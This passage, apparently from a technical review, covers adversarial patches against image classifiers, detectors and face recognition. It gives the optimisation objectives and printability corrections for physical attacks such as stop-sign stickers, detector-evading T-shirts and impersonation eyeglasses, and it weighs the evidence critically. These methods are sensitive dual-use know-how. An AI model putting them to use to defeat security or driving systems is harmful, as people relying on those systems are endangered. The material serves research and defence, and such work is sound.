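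Xiang and colleagues saw the same thing in the local scores, where patches produced extremely large values for the wrong class. *LanCe* (2019) likewise says that patches cause abnormal activations. It also describes them as patterns without meaning, which is too strong, since Karmon and colleagues' patches contain fur and eyes.

The widespread effect in the receptive-field results is compatible with the concentrated effect in the over-activation results, because a small change can be enough to flip a local prediction. A patch can therefore flip many local predictions by small margins while most of its effect comes from a few very large vectors.

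### Attention in transformers

The squares into which a typical vision transformer cuts a picture are 16 pixels on a side, which makes 196 for a 224-pixel picture. The network turns each square into a vector called a token. (Many papers call these squares "patches" too.) In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

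$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The network computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, both vectors of length $d$, from the tokens. ResNet-50 always gives each location a weight of 1/49 in its final average, but a transformer's weights depend on the image, so an attacker can change them. If all 196 scores are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 5.3 increases that token's weight to about 50%, and raising the score by 7.5 increases the weight to about 90%.

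One patch token can draw attention from nearly all the other tokens. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues explain in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) that the queries often form one cluster and the keys another. If the patch moves its token's key towards the cluster of queries, that key becomes the best match for nearly all of them.

Their clearest evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. They put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture near the top left corner, and ignored any detection box that lay mostly under it. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds objects. For one version of DETR, the AP fell from 54.4 to 31.8 when they optimised the patch only to make the detector miss objects, and to 2.1 when they also optimised it to attract attention in the first transformer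 layer. Optimising the patch only to attract attention also left an AP of 2.1. Three other versions kept an AP of 10 to 30 when the patch was optimised only for attention.

In DETR, a small patch in a corner suppressed detections across the whole picture. This counts against part of the salience explanation, which had led Brown and colleagues to expect that a detector would still find the other objects.

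### Convolutional networks versus transformers

Three studies of adversarial patches found vision transformers easier to fool than convolutional networks in most of their tests. Early studies of adversarial examples mostly found the opposite, but those studies tested faint changes to the whole image.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, took the most care to make the comparison fair. They trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size and accuracy, and attacked only photographs that both models classified correctly. Each attack targeted one photograph and succeeded if the model gave any wrong label. Replacing a single square of the transformer's grid, 0.5% of the picture, fooled DeiT-small in 61.5% of attacks and ResNet-50 in 30.6%. With two squares, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. DeiT-small was more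 robust to ordinary corruption. When 96 of the 196 squares were corrupted without any optimisation, it made errors on 7.4% of the photographs and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. Attention apparently helps a transformer ignore damaged squares, but an attacker can also exploit it to make the model focus on the squares they have altered.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that whether a transformer or a convolutional network withstands an attack better depends on how concentrated and how strong the change is. They used attention weights to find the most influential square of the image for the transformer, and gradients to find it for the convolutional network. The table gives the share of 2,500 photographs that each model still classified correctly.

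| What the attacker may change | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the pixels, all in one square | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, all in one square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, anywhere in the picture | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| One whole square, by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One whole square, by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One whole square, without limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

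DeiT-small did better against weak or scattered changes and worse against strong changes packed into one square. This difference explains most of the conflict with the earlier studies.

With a limit of 8/255 in one square, Gu and colleagues still found the transformer weaker, fooling DeiT-tiny in 11.2% of attempts and ResNet-18 in 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found the opposite under the same limit. They used the models' published weights and picked the square for each photograph, while Gu and colleagues retrained the convolutional networks and averaged over positions. Either difference could contribute to the disagreement. In a side test on a small ResNet, Gu and colleagues fooled the model in 51.3% of attempts when they trained it with one normalisation technique and in 71.1% when they added a second.

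A patch's effect also depends on the search method used to find it. Changing a token changes both the information being averaged and the weights in the average. When one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, a slight change in the scores hardly changes the weights, so the gradient through them is tiny. Lovisotto and colleagues found that it was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the averaged information. An ordinary gradient attack therefore leaves the weights mostly unchanged, even where a larger change in the scores would shift them. Their attack avoids this by raising the scores $s_{ij}$ directly.

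Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs. After an ordinary gradient attack, ResNet-50 still classified 55.1% correctly and a high-resolution version of the transformer DeiT-B 58.8%, so the transformer looked slightly stronger. When each step also used the gradients from earlier steps, a standard improvement called momentum, ResNet-50 classified 49.0% correctly and DeiT-B 41.7%, which reversed the ranking. ViT-B at the usual resolution classified 13.5% correctly after the ordinary attack, 3.1% after the attack with momentum, and 0.1% when momentum was combined with the attention goal. They acknowledge that placing the patch in the corner probably favours ResNet-50 in this comparison.

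These results don't apply equally to every design. Gu and colleagues fooled MLP-Mixer, which uses the same grid of squares but no attention, in about 31% of attempts, a rate similar to ResNet-50's. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, also resisted patches about as well as convolutional networks, although the much larger patches that Dutta and Zhang computed on Swin models nearly always worked. Kumar and Agarwal found that patches transferred poorly to transformers, but this doesn't contradict the attention explanation, because nobody had optimised those patches to attract a transformer's attention.

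The 61.5% for DeiT-small also depends on the patch lining up exactly with the grid. When Gu and colleagues computed patches for random positions, the rate fell to 47.9%, still above ResNet-50's. A finished patch stayed effective in about 8% of cases when they moved it by exactly one square, but in under 0.3% when they moved it by one pixel. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies this need for alignment as a weakness of earlier attacks. Someone who sticks a printed patch on an object can't control how it lines up with the grid, so the aligned figures overstate the physical risk.

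### What the position of the patch reveals

If receptive fields matter, a patch should work best near the centre of the image, where its pixels influence the most features of a convolutional network. Gu and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-18. Because photographers tend to put the main object in the centre, which could also explain the result, Gu and colleagues repeated the test with photographs whose objects were in the corners. The centre was still the best place for a patch. On DeiT-tiny, a patch worked about equally well in every position, as expected if every token can attend to every other.

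A strong enough patch can fool a convolutional network from almost anywhere in the image. Karmon and colleagues moved their universal patches across 100 photographs, two pixels at a time. On average, the network gave the target class at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions, and the original label was no longer the top prediction at 97%. The patches' pixel values were not clipped to the valid image range, so these figures are a rough upper limit on what a printed patch could do.

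Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, searched for the best position and the best pixels together. The search alternates between two steps:

1. **Update the pixels.** With the region mask $M$ fixed, run one round of the masked gradient loop, here to raise the loss for the correct label.
2. **Try moving the region.** Shift $M$ and the pattern together by two pixels up, down, left and right, and compute the loss for each. Keep the move that raises the loss most, or stay put if none does.

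Testing all four directions takes four extra runs of the model per round. To reduce the computation, another version tests one random direction. Because the search makes only small moves, it can get stuck in a poor area, so Rao and colleagues restarted it from several positions.

One test placed 8 × 8 pixel patches on 32 × 32 pixel images, outside the central 10 × 10 pixels. The error rate was the share of images the model misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without a patch.

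| Position of the patch | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | GTSRB (German traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Fixed, near the top left corner | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| Random | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Optimised, four directions | 100.0% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch was so effective everywhere that its position made no difference. On traffic signs, the fixed corner was a poor choice, perhaps because it often contains only background. Optimising the position seems to add little to random placement, but Rao and colleagues made 33 attempts on each picture and counted the model's worst result, so random placement already involved trying many positions. Optimising made more difference against models they had trained on moving patches.

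Even a sticker whose pattern hasn't been optimised can cause face recognition errors if it is in the right place. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) tested an ordinary cartoon-like sticker in every allowed position, keeping it off the eyes and mouth, on 1,000 faces from each of two collections. Among the faces for which some position worked, the successful positions formed clusters in 96.5% of cases in one collection and 97.8% in the other. A search that moves the sticker in small steps works only if good positions lie close together like this.

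The search can also cover the region's shape. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) does this for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by letting the entries of $M$ take any value between 0 and 1 so that gradients can adjust them. With $a$ and $b$ as adjustable constants, the attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')\big] + a\|M\|_1 + b\big(TV(M) + TV(\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards success on many pictures. The second adds up the entries of $M$, which favours a small region. The last term uses total variation ($TV$), which measures differences between neighbouring pixels, to discourage scattered specks. The result can be partly transparent, unlike an opaque sticker.

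### What should weaken a patch

If a patch outweighs the rest of the image because it affects many late features, smaller receptive fields should help by limiting it to a few. Xiang and colleagues built a provable defence on this idea, but they warn that small fields aren't enough on their own, since a few huge feature values can still dominate the average.

If patches work by over-activating the network, capping its internal values should weaken the attack. Yu and colleagues shortened any feature vector that was much longer than the average for its layer. This improved accuracy against universal patches, even when the attacker knew the model, which suggests that the large values are part of why the patches work.

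For transformers, the corresponding step is to limit how much attention weight one token can receive. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores $s_{ij}$ by a constant greater than 1, which spreads the weights more evenly. DeiT became more robust and lost little accuracy on ordinary images, while Swin, whose windows already limit attention, hardly improved. The salience explanation gives less specific guidance on defenses. It suggests letting a model report several objects instead of one, but this did not protect DETR.

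## Making the pattern survive printing and look ordinary

Most of the patches described so far existed only as image files, so the model received exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. A printed patch reaches the model through a printer, the light in the scene and a camera, each of which changes those values.

Sharif and colleagues, who made the printed glasses, measured these errors. When they altered every pixel of a face in a digital photograph, the attack always worked and changed those pixels by an average of only 1.7 levels on the 0–255 scale. When they printed and scanned a computed pattern, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel, more than 13 times the average change in the digital attack. The standard deviation was 38.2, which suggests that a minority of pixels had much larger errors.

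Faint changes could still work despite these averages, because their effects add up across the picture. Suppose the score is a weighted sum with equal-sized weights, and all 150,528 values in a picture move by 1.7 levels in the useful direction. The movements add up to about 256,000 levels. If the printing errors were random and independent, most would cancel, leaving a total of around 17,000. But real errors aren't independent. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and a tilted camera shifts the whole pattern, so the changes no longer line up with the weights they were computed for.

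The experiments fit this account. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) report in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that earlier researchers had printed faintly altered pictures that still fooled a classifier when photographed almost straight on, but that such pictures often stopped working after minor changes of view. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared digital and printed attacks in *Adversarial Camouflage* (not the 2026 face-recognition study of the same name). In image files, changes of at most 16/255 produced the chosen label for 132 of 150 photographs. In one printed test, they had to raise the limit to 128/255, and in another the attack failed even at that limit.

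A patch can change a pixel by 100 levels or more, so an error of 23 levels leaves most of the change intact. But an attacker can't change a whole face or street this much, so the change has to fit on something they can print and attach. The glasses covered about 6.5% of the picture.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

*Adversarial camera stickers* recounts an early dispute over whether printed attacks could work at all under realistic changes of view. Athalye and colleagues answered the doubts with expectation over transformation, the method that Brown and colleagues later adapted for the toaster sticker. With $\tau$ standing for any random change of view, and $x$ for a flat picture or the surface of an object, the attacker looks for

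$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\log p_t(\tau(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(\tau(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(\tau(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

The first term rewards the target label on the picture as the camera would capture it. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible pattern can drop the second term.

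For 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues simulated every rotation, scaled the brightness by factors from 0.5 to 2, and varied each colour channel separately to imitate printing errors. They then printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier gave the target label in 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs, and a correct label in only 2% and 10% respectively. These results cover only two objects. In simulation, the success rate averaged 83.4% across 200 combinations of object and target, but the standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so some combinations did far worse.

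A change that has to work under more conditions must be stronger. The average colour difference was about 100 times larger for the simulated 3D objects, which had to work at any rotation, than for flat pictures that had to tolerate rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. The change also may not work outside the simulated range, so the attacker has to guess which conditions will matter. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes. But adding more conditions doesn't always help. Woo and Lee (2026) found in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that simulating weather during the search didn't necessarily improve their patches and could make them worse.

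### Smoothness

Printers and cameras reproduce large blocks of colour much better than fine speckle. Sharif and colleagues therefore added a penalty called total variation, which is small when neighbouring pixels have similar values:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the pattern's value in row $i$ and column $j$. Take two 4 × 4 patterns, each with eight black pixels (0) and eight white ones (1). In a checkerboard, every pixel differs from the one below it and the one to its right. Nine pixels have both of these neighbours, and each contributes $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$, so the total is about 12.7. If the left half is black and the right half is white, only three of the nine differ from a neighbour, and each contributes 1, so the total is 3.

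If the camera moves back until each of its pixels averages a 2 × 2 block, the checkerboard becomes four identical grey pixels, but the half-and-half pattern still has a black side and a white side.

Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, showed how much a patch can depend on fine detail. Shao made the patch, 70 pixels on a side in a 224-pixel picture, without a smoothness penalty. A slight digital blur reduced the share of 1,000 photographs given the target label from 89.4% to 47.8%. Shifting all the patch's colours by the same amount made almost no difference.

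An attacker can also show the patch on a screen instead of printing it. Leonenkova and Shumitskaya (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed patches on a phone held in front of a face-recognition camera. They report that this removed the need for the smoothness penalty.

### Colours that a printer can produce

A printer can't produce every colour that a screen can. Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to a set $P$ of 30. They then gave each pixel colour $\hat p$ a non-printability score:

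$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey pixel scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey one at 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a white one scores 0.

The product works less well with a larger palette. If a colour is 0.5 away from all 30 printable colours, its score is $0.5^{30}$, or about one billionth, although the printer can't produce anything close to it. This may be partly why Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had trouble choosing a weight for the score and dropped it in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*.

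With both penalties, the search for the glasses pattern became

$$\arg\min_r\; \sum_{x \in X} L(x+r,\,t) + \kappa_1\,TV(r) + \kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer and $r$ is zero outside the frames. The weights $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ were 0.15 and 0.25. Sharif and colleagues found that these worked, but they couldn't afford to test many others. The search also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, because glasses slip.

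Even a printable colour may come out wrong. Sharif and colleagues recorded this error in a map $m$, where $m(q)$ is the colour the printer produces when sent $q$. To get colour $p$, they sent the $q$ that made $|p - m(q)|$ smallest. For example, if a printer prints 222 as 200, an attacker who wants 200 would send it 222.

That correction comes after the search. Xu and colleagues instead put the colour map inside the search, so that each step used the colours that would appear on the cloth. For the map, they fitted a quadratic formula to 960 pairs of digital and printed colours. *TRAP* (2026), which describes attacks on robot-control models, trains a small neural network to map the colours. Athalye and colleagues couldn't rely on a fixed map because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so they treated colour error as random, as they did changes of view.

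In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested whether a smaller palette weakens an attack, using simulated decals on vehicle roofs seen from above. They measured a printer's colours with a 216-colour chart and optimised patches with either the measured palette or an evenly spaced one. The measured palette strengthened the attack on three of six models that assign each pixel one of a fixed set of classes, but weakened it on two of four detectors. The choice of hues seemed to matter more than the number of colours. Palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and colour strength, but different hues, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, after subtracting the effect of a control patch of the same size.

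### Folds in cloth

Rotating and resizing a flat patch doesn't reproduce the way a shirt wrinkles. Xu and colleagues measured the wrinkles by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people who walked in it. Software located up to 128 corners of the checkerboard in each frame, and the researchers matched these corners between frames. They then used a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, to fill in the movement between the corners. For a point $p$ with coordinates $(\phi,\psi)$, the movement in one direction is

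$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(\|\hat p_i - p\|), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole cloth. Each term in the sum bends it around one corner $\hat p_i$. The software fits the constants so that the formula reproduces the measured movement of the corners. The search then applies these deformations to the pattern at random.

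Accounting for the shirt's folds when searching for a pattern improved the attack. In digital tests, the pattern hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 74% of frames, compared with 48% when the search ignored folds. With printed shirts, the rates were 57% and 37%. A pattern that other researchers had designed for flat cardboard reached only 18% on a shirt. Even with folds included, the effect dropped sharply when the wearer turned 30 degrees away and hid part of the pattern.

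### Distance and resolution

A camera that is far away records a large pattern with only a few pixels. Shrestha and colleagues express the loss of detail as

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of pattern pixels across the patch, $s$ is its width in metres, and $g$ is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. In their case, a pattern 256 pixels across filled a decal 2 metres wide, and each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres. This gives a $\rho$ of about 7.2, which means that the camera squeezes 7.2 pattern pixels into each of its own. The whole decal is only about 36 camera pixels wide. They blurred the pattern by a matching amount at every step so that the search couldn't rely on detail that would disappear.

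Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, instead built their patterns from small areas of uniform colour. At each step, an algorithm called SLIC groups pixels by a distance that combines position and colour:

$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

$D_s$ is the distance between a pixel and the centre of a group, $D_c$ is the difference between their colours, and $\omega$ sets the weight given to position. The algorithm replaces each pixel's colour with the average colour of its group, and the detector receives only this simplified pattern.

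To improve the pattern, the software has to pass the detector's gradient back through the grouping. Bagley and colleagues showed that if the groups stay fixed for a small step, each original pixel receives the average gradient of its group. The groups can change at the next step, so the search adjusts their boundaries as well as their colours. This method keeps sharp edges between blocks, unlike total variation, which tends to produce gradual transitions.

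In digital tests on photographs of people, an earlier patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 25.0, and two clustered patches lowered it to 22.2 and 16.3. Clustering a finished patch didn't help (average precision was 30.6), so the clusters have to be in place while the pattern forms. Bagley and colleagues tried many settings, so part of the clustered patches' small advantage in digital tests may come from picking good runs.

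Bagley and colleagues also displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away. The clustered patches lowered the detector's score more than the earlier patch at most distances, but all the patches generally became weaker as the camera moved away. The results also jumped sharply between neighbouring distances. These tests included real lenses and distances, but not ink, cloth or moving targets. The team also tried the patches physically on detectors that they hadn't used in the search, but wrote that the results weren't good enough to report.

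### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues combined several of these corrections in a method called Robust Physical Perturbations. The search minimises

$$\lambda\|M \odot \delta\|_p + NPS(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[L(x_i + T_i(M \odot \delta),\,t)\big]$$

The first term limits the size of the change, and the second penalises colours that can't be printed. The last averages the loss over photographs $x_i$ of the sign, where $T_i$ moves and tilts the pattern to match the sign in each photograph. The region mask $M$ keeps the changes on the sign.

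Eykholt et al. (2018) chose the mask for their road-sign attack in two stages. First, they let the search change the whole sign but penalised the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty pushes most changes to zero, so the remaining ones show where the classifier is most sensitive. They then put sticker-shaped regions over those areas and ran the search again. One design was a set of black and white rectangles that resembled abstract street art, and another spelled out words in the style of graffiti.

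In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Each photograph was one attempt, and it counted only if the classifier recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. The rectangles made the classifier output the target label, "Speed Limit 45", in all 15 positions, and the graffiti did so in 10. With only 15 attempts, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of around 80%. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the classifier gave the target 39% and "Stop" 30%.

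For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and drove along a straight road at no more than 20 miles per hour, filming from about 250 feet away until the car passed the sign. They classified every tenth frame, and the rectangular stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of those frames. They then computed a new pattern for a second classifier, with "Speed Limit 80" as the target. These stickers succeeded in 12 of 15 laboratory positions and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

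These tests were easier for the attacker than a real road would be. Eykholt and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, and the first was a small network that could classify only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign was in the same position as during the search. When the crop was partly random, the first classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% of cases and the second in 60%. Counting any wrong label, which could be just as dangerous, the rates were 90% and 100%. They did not test the vision system of a commercial car.

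### Patches that look ordinary

The stickers were meant to look like vandalism that drivers ignore. Other researchers have searched for patterns that both fool the model and look ordinary, which leaves fewer patterns to choose from and usually makes the attack weaker, larger or more fragile.

Brown and colleagues disguised the toaster sticker by making it resemble a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign. They concluded that it kept much of its power, but Karmon and colleagues reported that it had to be much larger than an undisguised patch to work as reliably. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes a patch disguised as a QR code.

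Duan and colleagues borrowed a technique called style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The attacker chooses a region and a picture with the desired look, such as rust or snow, and minimises

$$L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

$L_s$ compares the style of the result with that of the chosen picture, using a record of which neural network features tend to occur together, regardless of position. $L_c$ keeps the original content recognisable, $L_m$ is the smoothness penalty, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ rewards the attack. Raising $\lambda$ improved the success rate by up to 20% but gave the appearance less weight. Enlarging the region improved the success rate by up to 40%. The attacker also needs a new pattern for each object and style, so can't reuse one pattern everywhere as with a universal patch.

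Duan and colleagues asked 130 people whether altered photographs looked natural and realistic. The participants said yes for 80.7% of the camouflaged pictures, 77.3% of those with faint changes and 19.0% of those with an ordinary patch. They judged digital images, not printed objects, and the researchers had first removed every attack that failed. The test also included no unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how close 80.7% is to the score of a normal picture.

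Shao used a simpler method, limiting the patch's range of brightness to make it paler. The table shows how often each version produced the target label in digital tests.

| Brightness range | No distortion | Equal colour shift | Random colour errors of up to 20% | Slight blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.4% | 90.8% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 35% of full | 89.5% | 87.9% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
| 24% of full | 74.2% | 75.3% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

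The table suggests that pale patches are not robust enough for physical use, although Shao concluded that they are. Without distortion, the 35% patch was as successful as the original, but after a slight blur it was less than half as successful. A test on clean image files would not have shown this drop.

Image generators offer yet another way to constrain the appearance. A generator $G$ is a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, often a few hundred of them, into a realistic picture, for example of a dog. The attacker searches for a good $z$ instead of changing the pixels directly:

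$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,\tau}\big[L(A(G(z),x,\ell,\tau),\,t)\big]$$

As before, $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ at position $\ell$. Every candidate patch looks like something the generator could draw, but the most effective pattern is probably not among them. Alternatively, the attacker can train a generator specifically to produce patches. *Seeing Isn't Believing* does this, and notes that earlier targeted attacks often gave up either realism or the ability to work on a model whose internals the attacker doesn't know.

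### Making a pattern, testing it and hiding it

A photograph in which a printed patch fools the model shows that someone can make a working pattern. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the pattern works under varied conditions and whether people will overlook it.

Researchers usually establish the first claim and test the second over a limited range. Duan and colleagues printed their camouflage and photographed it from various angles and distances, but they present successful examples rather than a success rate. Bagley and colleagues criticise this practice of showing isolated successes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, calls for standard benchmarks. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes a stricter test that keeps one patch fixed in a digital reconstruction of a real scene and varies the distance,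 the target's pose and the camera's path in a controlled way.

Few researchers test whether people notice the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues argued that people would take their stickers for graffiti, but didn't report asking anyone. Duan and colleagues did ask people, but about image files rather than physical objects. Researchers have also shown human judges pictures of people wearing printed glasses. A guard or passer-by might still notice the object itself, even if the pattern looks ordinary in a picture.

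Simulation results also predict outdoor results poorly. Woo and Lee found that strips laid around a car were the most effective design in digital images, lowering the detector's score by 85.5% on average. With printed patterns, a patch on the roof worked better because the camera could see it more consistently. Shrestha and colleagues accounted for their measured colours, size limits and blur and still detected no effect from the printed decals. However, their test was too small to show whether printing had removed the effect, because it could rule out only success rates above 13.3% and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

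## Eyeglass frames and other accessories against face recognition

A camera at a door is easier to attack with a printed pattern than a camera above a road. People stand close to it and look at it, and the software then aligns each face to a standard position, so a pair of glasses covers nearly the same pixels each time.

### How a system recognises a face

Most face-recognition systems work in four steps:

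1. **Detect.** Find the part of the picture that contains a face.
2. **Align.** Rotate, shift and resize the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, then crop it to a fixed size.
3. **Compute features.** A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Engineers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar vectors.
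4. **Compare.** The system measures how similar the new vector is to one or more stored vectors, and accepts a match only above a threshold.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A phone compares the user's face with the owner's (verification), while a watchlist search compares a face with many people's (identification). A system that only has to name one of a fixed set of people can replace the comparison with a softmax layer, like an ordinary classifier.

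Accessories mostly act on the third step, by changing the pixels from which the network computes its features. An impersonator needs the first two steps to work normally. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition can attack detection instead, because the system can't recognise a face it hasn't found. Sharif and colleagues tried this on image files, but not with a camera, against the Viola-Jones detector, which was then the most widely used. The detector puts each part of the picture through a series of tests and rejects it at the first failure, so an attacker only has to make the face fail one test. The researchers hid 19 of 20 faces, but some of the changes were conspicuous. When they added accessories such as a blond wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses before altering the images further, they hid all 20 with much smaller changes.

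### Four objectives

The attacker's loss depends on the goal and on the kind of system. Let $x'$ be the altered picture, $y$ the wearer and $t$ the person the wearer wants to impersonate. For a system that compares vectors, let $f$ be the network that computes them, let $g_y$ and $g_t$ be stored photographs of the two people, and let $d(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v)$. *FACESEC* sets out the four cases:

| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
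|---|---|---|
| Names one of $N$ people | maximise $L(x',y)$ | minimise $L(x',t)$ |
| Compares feature vectors | maximise $d(f(x'),f(g_y))$ | minimise $d(f(x'),f(g_t))$ |

Only the pixels under the accessory may change, so the attacker can use the masked gradient loop for all four.

When a system compares face vectors, raising the similarity threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. Suppose the wearer's similarity to their own stored photograph is 0.7, their similarity to the target's is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4. To dodge, the wearer must lower the first similarity by 0.3, and to impersonate the target, they must raise the second by 0.3. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.5, impersonation requires an increase of 0.4, but dodging requires a decrease of only 0.2.

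### The printed glasses of 2016

Sharif and colleagues used a published network that recognises 2,622 celebrities to build two smaller systems, one for 10 people and one for 143. They enrolled the three researchers who would wear the glasses, because a system always misidentifies someone it doesn't know, which would have made the dodging test meaningless. The two systems named the right person in about 97% of test photographs.

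They first tested the attack on image files, using thick frames that covered about 6.5% of the picture. Dodging always worked. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the two smaller systems and in 91.7% of attempts on the large one, which had 2,622 people enrolled. They suggest that with so many people enrolled, other people's classes sometimes lie between the wearer's and the target's, which makes the target harder to reach.

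For the physical test, the researchers photographed each wearer 30 to 50 times without the frames and used the photographs to search for a smooth, printable pattern. A full search took more than four hours on a laptop. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to a real pair of glasses. Each person then sat for four more sessions, one for each goal on each system. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs, and each photograph counted as one attempt. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

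| People enrolled | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

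Wearer C's results on the ten-person system come from larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. With the standard frames, C did not dodge that system in any photograph. C was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the system had learned to associate glasses with C.

The last column counts an impersonation only if the target's share exceeds a threshold. For the ten-person system, the threshold was 0.85, which stopped every accidental match in the test data and still accepted 92.3% of genuine photographs. For the larger system, it was 0.90, which accepted 92.0% of genuine photographs and let through 0.4% of false matches. Raising the threshold enough to stop those too would have cut genuine acceptances to 41.4%.

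The threshold stopped the two weak impersonations, made two others succeed less often and had no effect on the last two. Sharif and colleagues argue that success in one photograph out of six may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited tries. Their figures, though, support this only for a door with no threshold.

The percentages also make the evidence look larger than it is. All the photographs in a session show one person in one pair of glasses in one room, so the impersonation results come from six pairs of glasses, not a few hundred independent trials. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a street camera would operate in light and at distances they didn't test. They also didn't ask anyone whether the glasses looked suspicious.

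### Finding glasses by querying Face++

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they couldn't see. They uploaded photographs of the same ten people, which the service used to train a recogniser. For each query, Face++ returned the three most likely names and their confidence scores.

They used a method called particle swarm optimisation, which starts with 25 random pairs of glasses. In each round, every pair moves partly towards the best version of itself so far and partly towards the best pair that any member of the swarm has found. When the target is among the three names, the value to minimise is

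$$\text{rank of target} \times \frac{\text{top score}}{\text{target's score}}$$

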